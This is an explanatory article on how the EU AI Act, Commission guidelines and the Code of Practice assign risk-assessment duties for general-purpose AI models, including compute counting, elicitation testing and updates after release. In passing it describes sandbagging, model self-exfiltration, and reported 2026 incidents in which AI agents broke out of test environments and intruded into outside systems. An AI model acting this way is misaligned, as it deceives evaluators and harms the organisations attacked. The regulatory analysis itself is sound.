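# Modified general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act: who must assess them and who answers for them

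## The EU rules, the parties they bind and how training compute is counted

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Its duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops such a model and brings it to the EU market under its own name. The European Commission supervises providers through its AI Office.

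After a provider releases a model, other companies usually fine-tune it (train it further on additional data), connect it to tools, or wrap it in software that lets it plan and act over many steps. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can download and alter them, and can even remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. These changes can affect what the model can do and how much harm it can cause, which raises the legal question of who must assess the risk and who answers for it. Most of the answer is in the Act, guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice from the same month.

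### Models, systems and the companies around them

Under the Act, a model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the product built around it, with an interface, standing instructions and perhaps access to files or the web. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. The Act has separate rules for models and systems, but a model covered by Chapter V remains covered when someone builds it into a product. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the Union has also placed the model on the market, so it must meet both sets of duties.

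Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many different tasks competently, but gives no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. Under their indicator, a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can either generate language (text or speech) or turn text into images or video. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 of them. However, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, and a model below the threshold still counts as one if it can handle a wide range of tasks.

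The provider is the person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the Union market under its own name or trademark. It need not charge for the model or be established in the EU. If company A commissions a model from company B and then releases it, A is the provider. A website that only hosts the file does not count as a provider. "Placing on the market" means the first supply in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission interprets this broadly to include access through a programming interface (API), a download, a cloud service or a mobile app. It also includes purely internal use that is essential to a service for third parties or affects people's rights in the Union.

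A downstream provider builds a model, usually someone else's, into an AI system and supplies that system. It must meet the rules that apply to the system, while the upstream company keeps the duties for the model. Those duties move only if the upstream company has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market and the downstream company sells a product containing the model there anyway. The Commission then treats the downstream company as the model's provider.

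A downstream modifier changes the model itself, without being the original provider or acting on its behalf. A firm can be both a downstream modifier and a downstream provider, for instance when it fine-tunes a model and sells a chatbot that runs on the result. The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider in its own right. The European Commission considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission treats everything the original provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so further training by that provider, or by a contractor working for it, does not create a new model.

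Fine-tuning through an API falls between the two. The customer supplies the data and chooses the aim, but the training runs on the provider's machines and the provider keeps the resulting weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control over the weights may be an important factor.

### What a provider owes

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under Article 53:

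- to write technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation, keep it up to date, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- to give companies that want to build the model into their systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way of identifying and respecting rightsholders who have reserved their rights;
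- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Article 54 also requires providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties if they meet certain conditions.

Compliance has been uneven, most visibly with the fourth duty. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded five published summaries against the Act and failed only one, Microsoft's for its Phi model. Small teams, such as the Swiss group behind the Apertus model, did well. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries as of March 2026, seven months after the duty began to apply.

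A second, heavier set of duties applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models"). Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant effect on the Union market because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model enters this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model meets the first condition once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability, so the standard changes as the field advances.

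Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute beforehand and, if the estimate is above 10^25, to notify it then rather than wait for the release. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must show this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards do not support the argument, because the Commission takes the view that a model with mitigations still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing.

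Article 55 then adds four continuing duties, which the European Commission summarises in its questions and answers on the guidelines:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether they come from the development of the model, its release or its use;
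- to track and document serious incidents, and report them with possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The AI Office counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents under the third of these duties. It gives the example of "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, meaning that someone steals them or the model copies itself to an outside system.

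### The Act, the guidelines and the Code

Only the Act is legally binding, and the guidelines set out the Commission's interpretation of it. Providers are free to disagree with that interpretation, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on it. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The 10^25 threshold is in Article 51(2) of the Act, and the Commission can adjust it only through a formal procedure, a delegated act. The 10^23 indicator and the one-third criterion appear only in the guidelines, so a court could set either aside, and the Commission could rewrite both without amending the Act. A modifier who stays below one third therefore has good grounds to expect that the Commission will not take action against it, but it has no legal exemption.

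Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, in a process with more than 1,400 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 and concern every provider, while its chapter on safety and security is for the few companies with systemic-risk models. The Commission states in its questions and answers on the Code that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, but companies that sign it commit themselves to its measures, and the AI Office checks whether they keep to them.

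In return, the European Commission will concentrate its supervision of signatories on that check, and may treat commitments they have carried out as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show that it complies another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's point by point. It should also expect more requests for information. Under the Act, only harmonised technical standards will give a formal presumption of conformity. Signing the Code does not give one, but the Code is meant to serve until those standards exist.

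The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, a news report from August 2025, counted 26 on the first list. The full signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and the Newswav report quoted its view that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. The absence of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba matters especially for modified models, because all three have published models whose weights anyone can download and change.

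Neither the guidelines nor the Code appears to have changed since July 2025. The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025 (reference C(2025) 5045), and their official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), showed no newer version in May 2026. One law firm's update on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026. A mistyped year is the most likely explanation, because the day and month match the 2025 publication and the update lists the guidelines among several real events of summer 2026, but a reissue two months after the May check remains possible. The Commission still presented the 10 July 2025 version of the Code in September 2026. It has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027 if the period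 runs from publication.

### Dates, powers and enforcement so far

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission extends this grace period to the model's entire lifecycle. The Commission also holds that a provider's later training creates no new model, so the 2027 deadline seems to cover updated versions of an early-2025 model too, provided they come from the same pre-training run.

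The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change, and enforcement began on schedule, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported.

The Commission can request information from a provider (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92), and request corrective measures, up to a recall of the model from the market (Article 93). It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. For an evaluation, the Commission may demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access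 that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings for a fine. Providers have at least 21 days to respond in writing to preliminary findings.

According to the European Commission's answer on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office still prefers the "technical compliance dialogue", the informal exchange it held with providers during the year without enforcement, and keeps its formal powers in reserve. Complaints can also start an inquiry. Article 89(2) gives downstream providers the right to complain about the provider of the model they build on, and the AI Office opened a channel for these complaints on 31 July 2026.

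The AI Office soon took its first formal step by sending out requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026; his firm represents model providers and dealt with the requests directly. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. That is probably when they were announced, since Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about them on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than thirty companies had received requests.

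One set of the AI Office's questions covered safety and security, external evaluation, and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had published no summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. In an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said about ten firms received the first set and about twenty the second. Mondaq gives a figure of more than thirty for the second set alone, but this looks like the total for both. The AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information", but a provider that ignores one or gives a misleading answer risks the full fine under Article 101.

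The safety questions followed incidents that summer. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had intruded into the systems of three organisations during tests. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients of the questions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. "Investigating" is imprecise here, because a request for information comes before any formal inquiry.

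*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The same newsletter carries an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. All the enforcement steps made public by late November 2026 were requests for information, and none of the reported requests concerned a company that had modified someone else's model.

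### Counting training compute

Since so much depends on whether a model is above or below a line in FLOP, the rules for counting matter. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives "training compute" two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model it is the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. For a systemic-risk model, or to find out whether a model is one, it is the cumulative compute, a broader sum that in principle takes in everything that added to the model's capabilities before deployment. (Readers who look this up should go to paragraphs 118 and 119. In the version of 18 July 2025 the cross-references elsewhere in the text point to 115 and 116, which deal with other things.)

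If a developer has a model generate 100 training examples and keeps only the best ten, the cumulative count includes the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer merges the weights of several existing models, the compute used to train each of them counts too. The developer may leave out evaluations and red-teaming, failed experiments that only informed the researchers, and the training of reward models that score a model's answers. It may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities it distils into a smaller one. This last exclusion is generous, because much of a distilled model's ability can come from compute that its total leaves out.

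Developers can estimate the number in either of two ways. One works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The factor of six comes from the way a neural network learns: each token costs roughly two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network and four on the way back, when the training procedure works out how to adjust each parameter. The Commission's Model D, an unnamed language model, has 1.54 billion parameters and learned from 18 trillion tokens, which gives

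6 × 1.54 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12 ≈ 1.66 × 10^23 FLOP.

That exceeds the threshold for a general-purpose model and is about a sixtieth of the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The formula is an approximation for large "dense" transformer models, which use all their parameters on every token.

The other way works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that peak they reached. Model H in the same annex used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, so N × L is 370,000 × 3,600 seconds. With a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the product is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the Commission gives 6.5 × 10^23). On the same assumptions, a developer would need about 5.6 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, or a little over three weeks on 10,000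 chips.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a model's training compute exceeds a threshold. Model A in the annex has 3.8 billion parameters, but its training compute was 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 threshold. Model C has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which brought its training compute to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Providers may use any method of estimation that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and must document their assumptions. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. The guidelines contain no rule for an estimate whose margin of error spans a threshold.

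## A developer tests its own model with tools and scaffolding, before and after release

In the simplest case, a developer that has signed the Code is about to release a systemic-risk model for coding. It keeps the weights on its own servers, sells access through an API, and runs the model in its own coding assistant, where the model can edit files and use a terminal. Nobody else changes the model, so the developer is clearly its provider and must assess it. It is less clear how much of the surrounding software belongs in the assessment. On its own, the model can only write a command as text, but with a terminal it can run the command, read the error message and try again. Customers may later attach tools that the developer never supplied.

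*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) treats copies of a model with different tools or safeguards as versions of one model. A signatory must consider all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced version, that same version with few or no safeguards, and any widely used version.

Before release, the developer must carry out a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; large-scale cyber-attacks; loss of human control over the model; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For a coding model, cyber-attacks are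 the most obvious concern, because a model that can find flaws in programs can help to exploit them as well as repair them.

### How hard the testers must try

Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, it must be at least state of the art and must reduce the risk that testers underestimate the model because they gave it too little time or poor tools. It must also reduce the risk of deception, such as "sandbagging", where a model detects that it is being tested and performs worse on purpose.

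The appendix gives six examples of what testers can adjust. In a test of whether the coding model can break into a computer network, they might do the following:

- test-time compute: let the model reason for longer or make more attempts;
- rate limits: lift the caps on how many requests it can send;
- scaffolding: write a program that keeps notes for the model and restarts it when it gets stuck;
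- tools: give it a terminal, a debugger and a network scanner;
- fine-tuning: train it on similar tasks, or train away its refusals;
- prompting: rewrite its instructions after studying why it failed.

The number of attempts alone can change a result completely. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

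1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that breaks into the test network once in ten attempts has a 72% chance of doing so at least once in twelve. An attacker who can see whether a break-in has worked needs only one success, so the higher figure is often the relevant one. The gain from repeated attempts is usually smaller when averaged over many tasks, because some tasks are easy for a model and others are impossible.

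Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models already accept among themselves. A developer therefore cannot meet the standard merely by testing as its competitors do. It may use a less advanced method only if that method is enough to rule out the risk conclusively.

Under Appendix 3.4, testers need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers often have a "helpful-only" version for this purpose, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones. Testers also need engineering support and time to find software bugs and refusals that make the model look weaker than it is. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators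 must also test the model to the same standards. The developer can do without them if an early search finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Appendix 3.2 also sets two minimum requirements. One is that the testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. Careful prompting may be enough if the scenario involves a lone amateur, but for an organised criminal group the testers need engineers who can build a scaffold. The Code does not specify what resources testers should assume these attackers have. Its rules on protecting models against theft describe one class of attacker as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. A four-week test period would look short by that standard, but the Code does not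 apply those figures to elicitation.

The other minimum requirement is that tests match the context in which people are expected to use the model, for example by using equivalent scaffolding and tools.

### What developers have reported

The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compares what eight developers had reported about elicitation by November 2025 with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found relevant information for three of the eight developers.

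| Developer and model | Attempts and computing time | Tools and scaffolding | Versions without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible limits on output in cyber tests; best of five attempts in virology; extended reasoning in CBRN and alignment tests | Code editor and terminal in cyber tests; resets and automatic summaries in one of them; tools and agent software in CBRN tests | Helpful-only versions in CBRN tests |
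| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Best of twelve attempts in cyber tests; several runs per task in tests of AI self-improvement | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolding "where relevant" | Helpful-only versions "where relevant" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 50 retries in tests for deception; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours in machine-learning research | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolding in cyber, research and deception tests | None listed |

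The entry is "Not Mentioned" for the other five: Meta (Llama 4), xAI (Grok-4), DeepSeek (R1), Z.ai (GLM-4.6) and Alibaba Cloud (Qwen3-Max). Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code, so Appendix 3.2 does not bind them. However, xAI has signed the safety chapter.

The three positive entries also differ in how much an outsider can learn from them. Google DeepMind's two time budgets for machine-learning research both total about 32 hours, so a reader can see how the company balanced a few long runs against many short ones. OpenAI's system card, the report it published with the model, does not specify which tests used a helpful-only version or a special scaffold, so a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate efforts to elicit its abilities.

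Public documents are only partial evidence of compliance, because the full account goes to the AI Office in the Model Report. A developer that has published nothing about elicitation may still have described it there in detail. In the report, a signatory must explain how it elicited the model in each relevant evaluation, compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place to those of the fully elicited model, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation. The public gets a summary, with sensitive details removed, only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

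The institute's comparison covers models from 2025. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says the company publishes system cards "with major releases". If OpenAI adds a tool between major releases, outsiders may never learn how it tested the model with that tool, even if the AI Office does.

### Planned tools, rivals' tools and tools that do not exist yet

The coding model will lack three tools on the day of its release. The first is a web browser, which the developer plans to add three months later. The second is a disassembler, a program that turns finished software back into readable instructions and so helps to find flaws in programs whose source code is secret. Competitors' models already work with disassemblers, but the developer has no plans to offer one. The third is a tool that nobody has invented yet.

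The browser is the easiest of the three. Appendix 3.2 covers integrations "planned or considered for the model", so the testers must give the model an equivalent browser before release. "Considered" is broader than "planned" and would include a browser that the company had discussed but not approved. The wording also doesn't specify whose plans count. If a large customer has told the developer that it will connect the model to its payment system, that integration probably counts too.

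The disassembler falls under a separate rule with three conditions: people currently use such a tool with similar models, the developer knows this, and the developer cannot exclude a similar use of its own model. The third condition depends on how the developer sells the model. Customers who use the model through an API can connect it to almost any tool, because the model only has to write a request and the customer's own software carries it out. A developer that sells API access can therefore hardly exclude use with a disassembler. It could exclude that use if it offered the model only in its own assistant, with a fixed set of tools. A ban in the terms of use excludes little in practice unless the developer can detect and stop breaches.

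The Code makes it harder for a company to benefit from not looking under the second condition, because it also requires signatories to gather information about the wider market and to monitor their models after release. Its examples of suitable methods include studying the capabilities of other models and watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. A developer that used these methods would soon come across a tool that its competitors advertise.

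The uninvented tool meets neither rule, because nobody has planned or considered it and nobody uses it with a similar model. Recital (b) of the Code is broader. It states that the chapter concerns models, not systems, but adds that the assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, other software into which someone may integrate the model, and the computing resources available when it runs. A tool can be reasonably foreseeable before anyone has built it. If disassemblers for AI models get better every few months, the developer can expect one that works faster and on more kinds of software than any available at the time of the test. It can also expect computing to become cheaper, so that customers will let the model work on a task for longer. Even the recital does not cover a kind of tool that no competent engineer would have predicted.

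Samwald and colleagues do not define "reasonably foreseeable", although they use this or similar wording in several places. Signatories must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that reaches a higher level of risk. They must act before going ahead if a risk will foreseeably soon become unacceptable. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their judgement of the risk would fail. All these uses concern what a developer could expect from the information it has. Recital (g) gives some idea of how far ahead it should look, because signatories recognise there that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends when they identify risks. Ignoring a clear trend because the next step had not yet happened would be hard to reconcile with this.

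This leaves a difference between the recital, where signatories "recognise" what an assessment should include, and the appendix, where they commit to specific tests. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a method for resolving such questions of interpretation. It studies Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and interprets the Code by its wording, context and purpose. It also takes account of proportionality and the principle that a rule should have practical effect.

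If one reads Appendix 3.2 in the same way, its wording favours the shorter list of planned tools and tools already in use. But the appendix introduces that list with "at least", and the general duty to minimise under-elicitation still applies. If a disassembler makes the model much better at finding flaws, a state-of-the-art test of its cyber capabilities should probably include one, whether or not customers will have it. The context and purpose also favour a broad reading, since recital (i) has signatories interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Proportionality limits how far the developer must go, because it could test hypothetical tools indefinitely. The most defensible reading is that the developer must test the model with the browser and the disassembler. It can extrapolate to foreseeable improvements, for example by measuring how scores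 rise with more computing time. It cannot test the model with an unforeseeable tool, and has to deal with that possibility in other ways.

The earlier *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) was looser. It committed signatories to consider the setting in which they might sell the model or people might use it, but it lacked the test based on plans or competitors' practice that appears in the final version's appendix. The drafters also thought they might one day need additional measures for models used in agents. The final chapter has no separate set of measures for agents, but its general rules refer throughout to tools and scaffolding as sources of risk, conditions for testing and reasons to test again.

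The commitments fell from sixteen in the draft to ten in the final safety chapter. Many of the draft's measures already had some precedent in the industry. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the measures. It does not treat these passages as proof of compliance.

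### Allowing for what the tests missed

Under Measure 4.1, the developer must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must decide in advance how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and it must add a safety margin when it compares its results with them.

The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests underestimated it, or that people get around the safeguards. The Code gives no number for the margin and requires only that it be appropriate to the risk. It does mention the accuracy of similar past assessments as one consideration, so a developer with a record of underestimating its models should leave a wider margin.

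METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how this could work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, wrote it as a template for companies and does not claim that it would keep risks acceptable. In the August version, a model reaches one tier for cyber-attacks if, when fully elicited, it can solve half the time tasks that take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose that the coding model succeeds half the time on tasks that take such an expert five hours. If better scaffolds doubled the task length its predecessor could handle within a year of release, the developer should expect the new model to reach about ten hours, which is above the tier. The developer would then have to treat the model as having already reached the tier and add the corresponding safeguards, or explain why the comparison with the predecessor does not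 hold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the company's framework under the Code, takes a similar approach. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later do in real use, because scaffolding and elicitation techniques improve. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. A model can reach its highest tier for cyber-attacks if, "tool-augmented" and without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. A developer that tested only the bare model could not show that the model was below such a tier.

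OpenAI's published framework contains no tiers for harmful manipulation. The company calls its approach exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing before release. The Code, however, allows signatories to replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four that are always on the list, which include manipulation. The full framework goes only to the AI Office and may contain more.

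Because a margin cannot cover everything, Measure 7.2 also requires the developer to explain in detail in the Model Report why the risks are acceptable, and to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For the coding model, these might include a freely available scaffold raising its score on cyber tasks above a certain level, customers beginning to run it without supervision on industrial control systems, or the cost of running it falling to a tenth. If one of these happens, the developer has to reconsider whether the risks are acceptable.

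The Code can deal this way with much of what a tool not yet invented might do. The developer cannot test the model with the tool, and may not be able to describe it, but it can state how much additional capability its safety case would withstand. The usefulness of that statement depends on how precisely the developer writes the conditions. A score on a named test, for example, would be much easier for the developer and the AI Office to check than "a major advance in scaffolding".

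The developer may not release the model until it has made the risks acceptable. Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider proceeding because a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office and the signatories discussed these clauses in July 2026 at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where they work out how to apply the Code. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

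### Adding a tool or more training after release

Three months after the release, the developer adds the browser and trains the model further so that it can work on a task for a whole day without help. Under the European Commission's lifecycle rule (paragraphs 22 to 24 of the guidelines), the updated version is still the same model, even if the developer renames it, because it comes from the same large pre-training run.

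The developer does not have to write a new set of documents for each update, but it must keep the existing ones current and continue assessing risks. The European Commission expects both continuous measures and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The rule also means that a provider whose model is just below the threshold for systemic risk must keep track of its compute throughout the model's lifecycle. If it released a model after 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later spends another 2 × 10^24 FLOP on training it, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is then presumed to have systemic risk, and the provider has to notify the Commission.

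The browser does not add to this total. A tool can make a model far more useful to an attacker without additional training compute, so the compute thresholds do not account for it. The guidelines do consider tools when a provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider is then "strongly advised" to tell the Commission about expected tool use. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially, which could include adding a powerful tool.

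The Code deals with tools more directly for signatories with systemic-risk models. They must run lighter tests throughout a model's lifecycle, at trigger points they set in advance. Many of these tests can be automated. The developer can define the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users with access, computing power at run time, or what the model can reach and use. METR suggests testing after each phase of further training, before the model gets new tools, before new teams receive it, and at each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). If a light test raises concern, the developer must widen the assessment or repeat it in full.

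Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions stated in the report has come about;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing power at run time;
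- people use the model, or build it into systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or a near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one;
- better test methods or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

Training the model further so that it can work for a whole day almost certainly requires an update. It is less clear whether adding the browser does, because the developer already tested the model with an equivalent one before release. If the assessment showed that the risk was acceptable with a browser, adding one does not undermine the case for safety. A stricter reading is possible, because the examples include additional tools. The two readings may differ little in practice. Signatories need not repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate, so an update for the browser could rely largely on the earlier tests.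 Developers therefore have a reason, besides the requirement itself, to test planned tools thoroughly before release.

The deadline depends on who caused the change. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the full reassessment and the updated report before offering the new version on the market. If the change comes from outside, for example when customers start using a new scaffold, the developer must complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the reason for it. The model may remain available with the new scaffold in the meantime. If the developer finds that the risk is no longer acceptable, or soon will not be, it must restore an acceptable level before going on, if necessary by restricting access or withdrawing the model.

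The developer must give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of approving it internally. If the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may delay this by up to 15 business days, provided that it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The measure does not require the developer to wait for the AI Office's approval. The developer is therefore the first to judge whether a change is material and whether the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can check that judgement only afterwards.

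The developer must also supply an updated report, based on a new full assessment, at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. It can skip this if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. Because the second exception does not contain the word "materially", a company that adds ten small tools over six months still has to assess their combined effect at the end of the period, even if none of them would have triggered an update on its own.

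The developer can meet these duties only if it finds out how people use the model. Because it also runs its own coding assistant, Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor the model as part of that product. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. CADE reported that, at the July 2026 meeting, the AI Office presented the analysis of real use as a complement to testing before release. This analysis is also the most likely way for a developer to learn of a tool it did not foresee.

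### The lighter route for models that add no new risk

Many updates make a model cheaper or faster without making it more dangerous. Appendix 2 of the Code allows a signatory to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model. The comparison is between individual versions, so the developer can use the first release of its coding model as the reference for a later version. It compares the two separately for each risk, so the later version may pass for biological weapons but not for cyber-attacks.

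The reference model itself has to meet three conditions:

- it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report, or it was already on the market before the publication of the Code's safety chapter;
- the signatory knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for models that the signatory developed itself;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

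The new version must then meet three more conditions. The developer must not reasonably foresee a materially different way for harm to occur. The new version must not score higher than the reference model on relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and small gains that do not materially raise the risk. And there must be no known difference in its design, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk.

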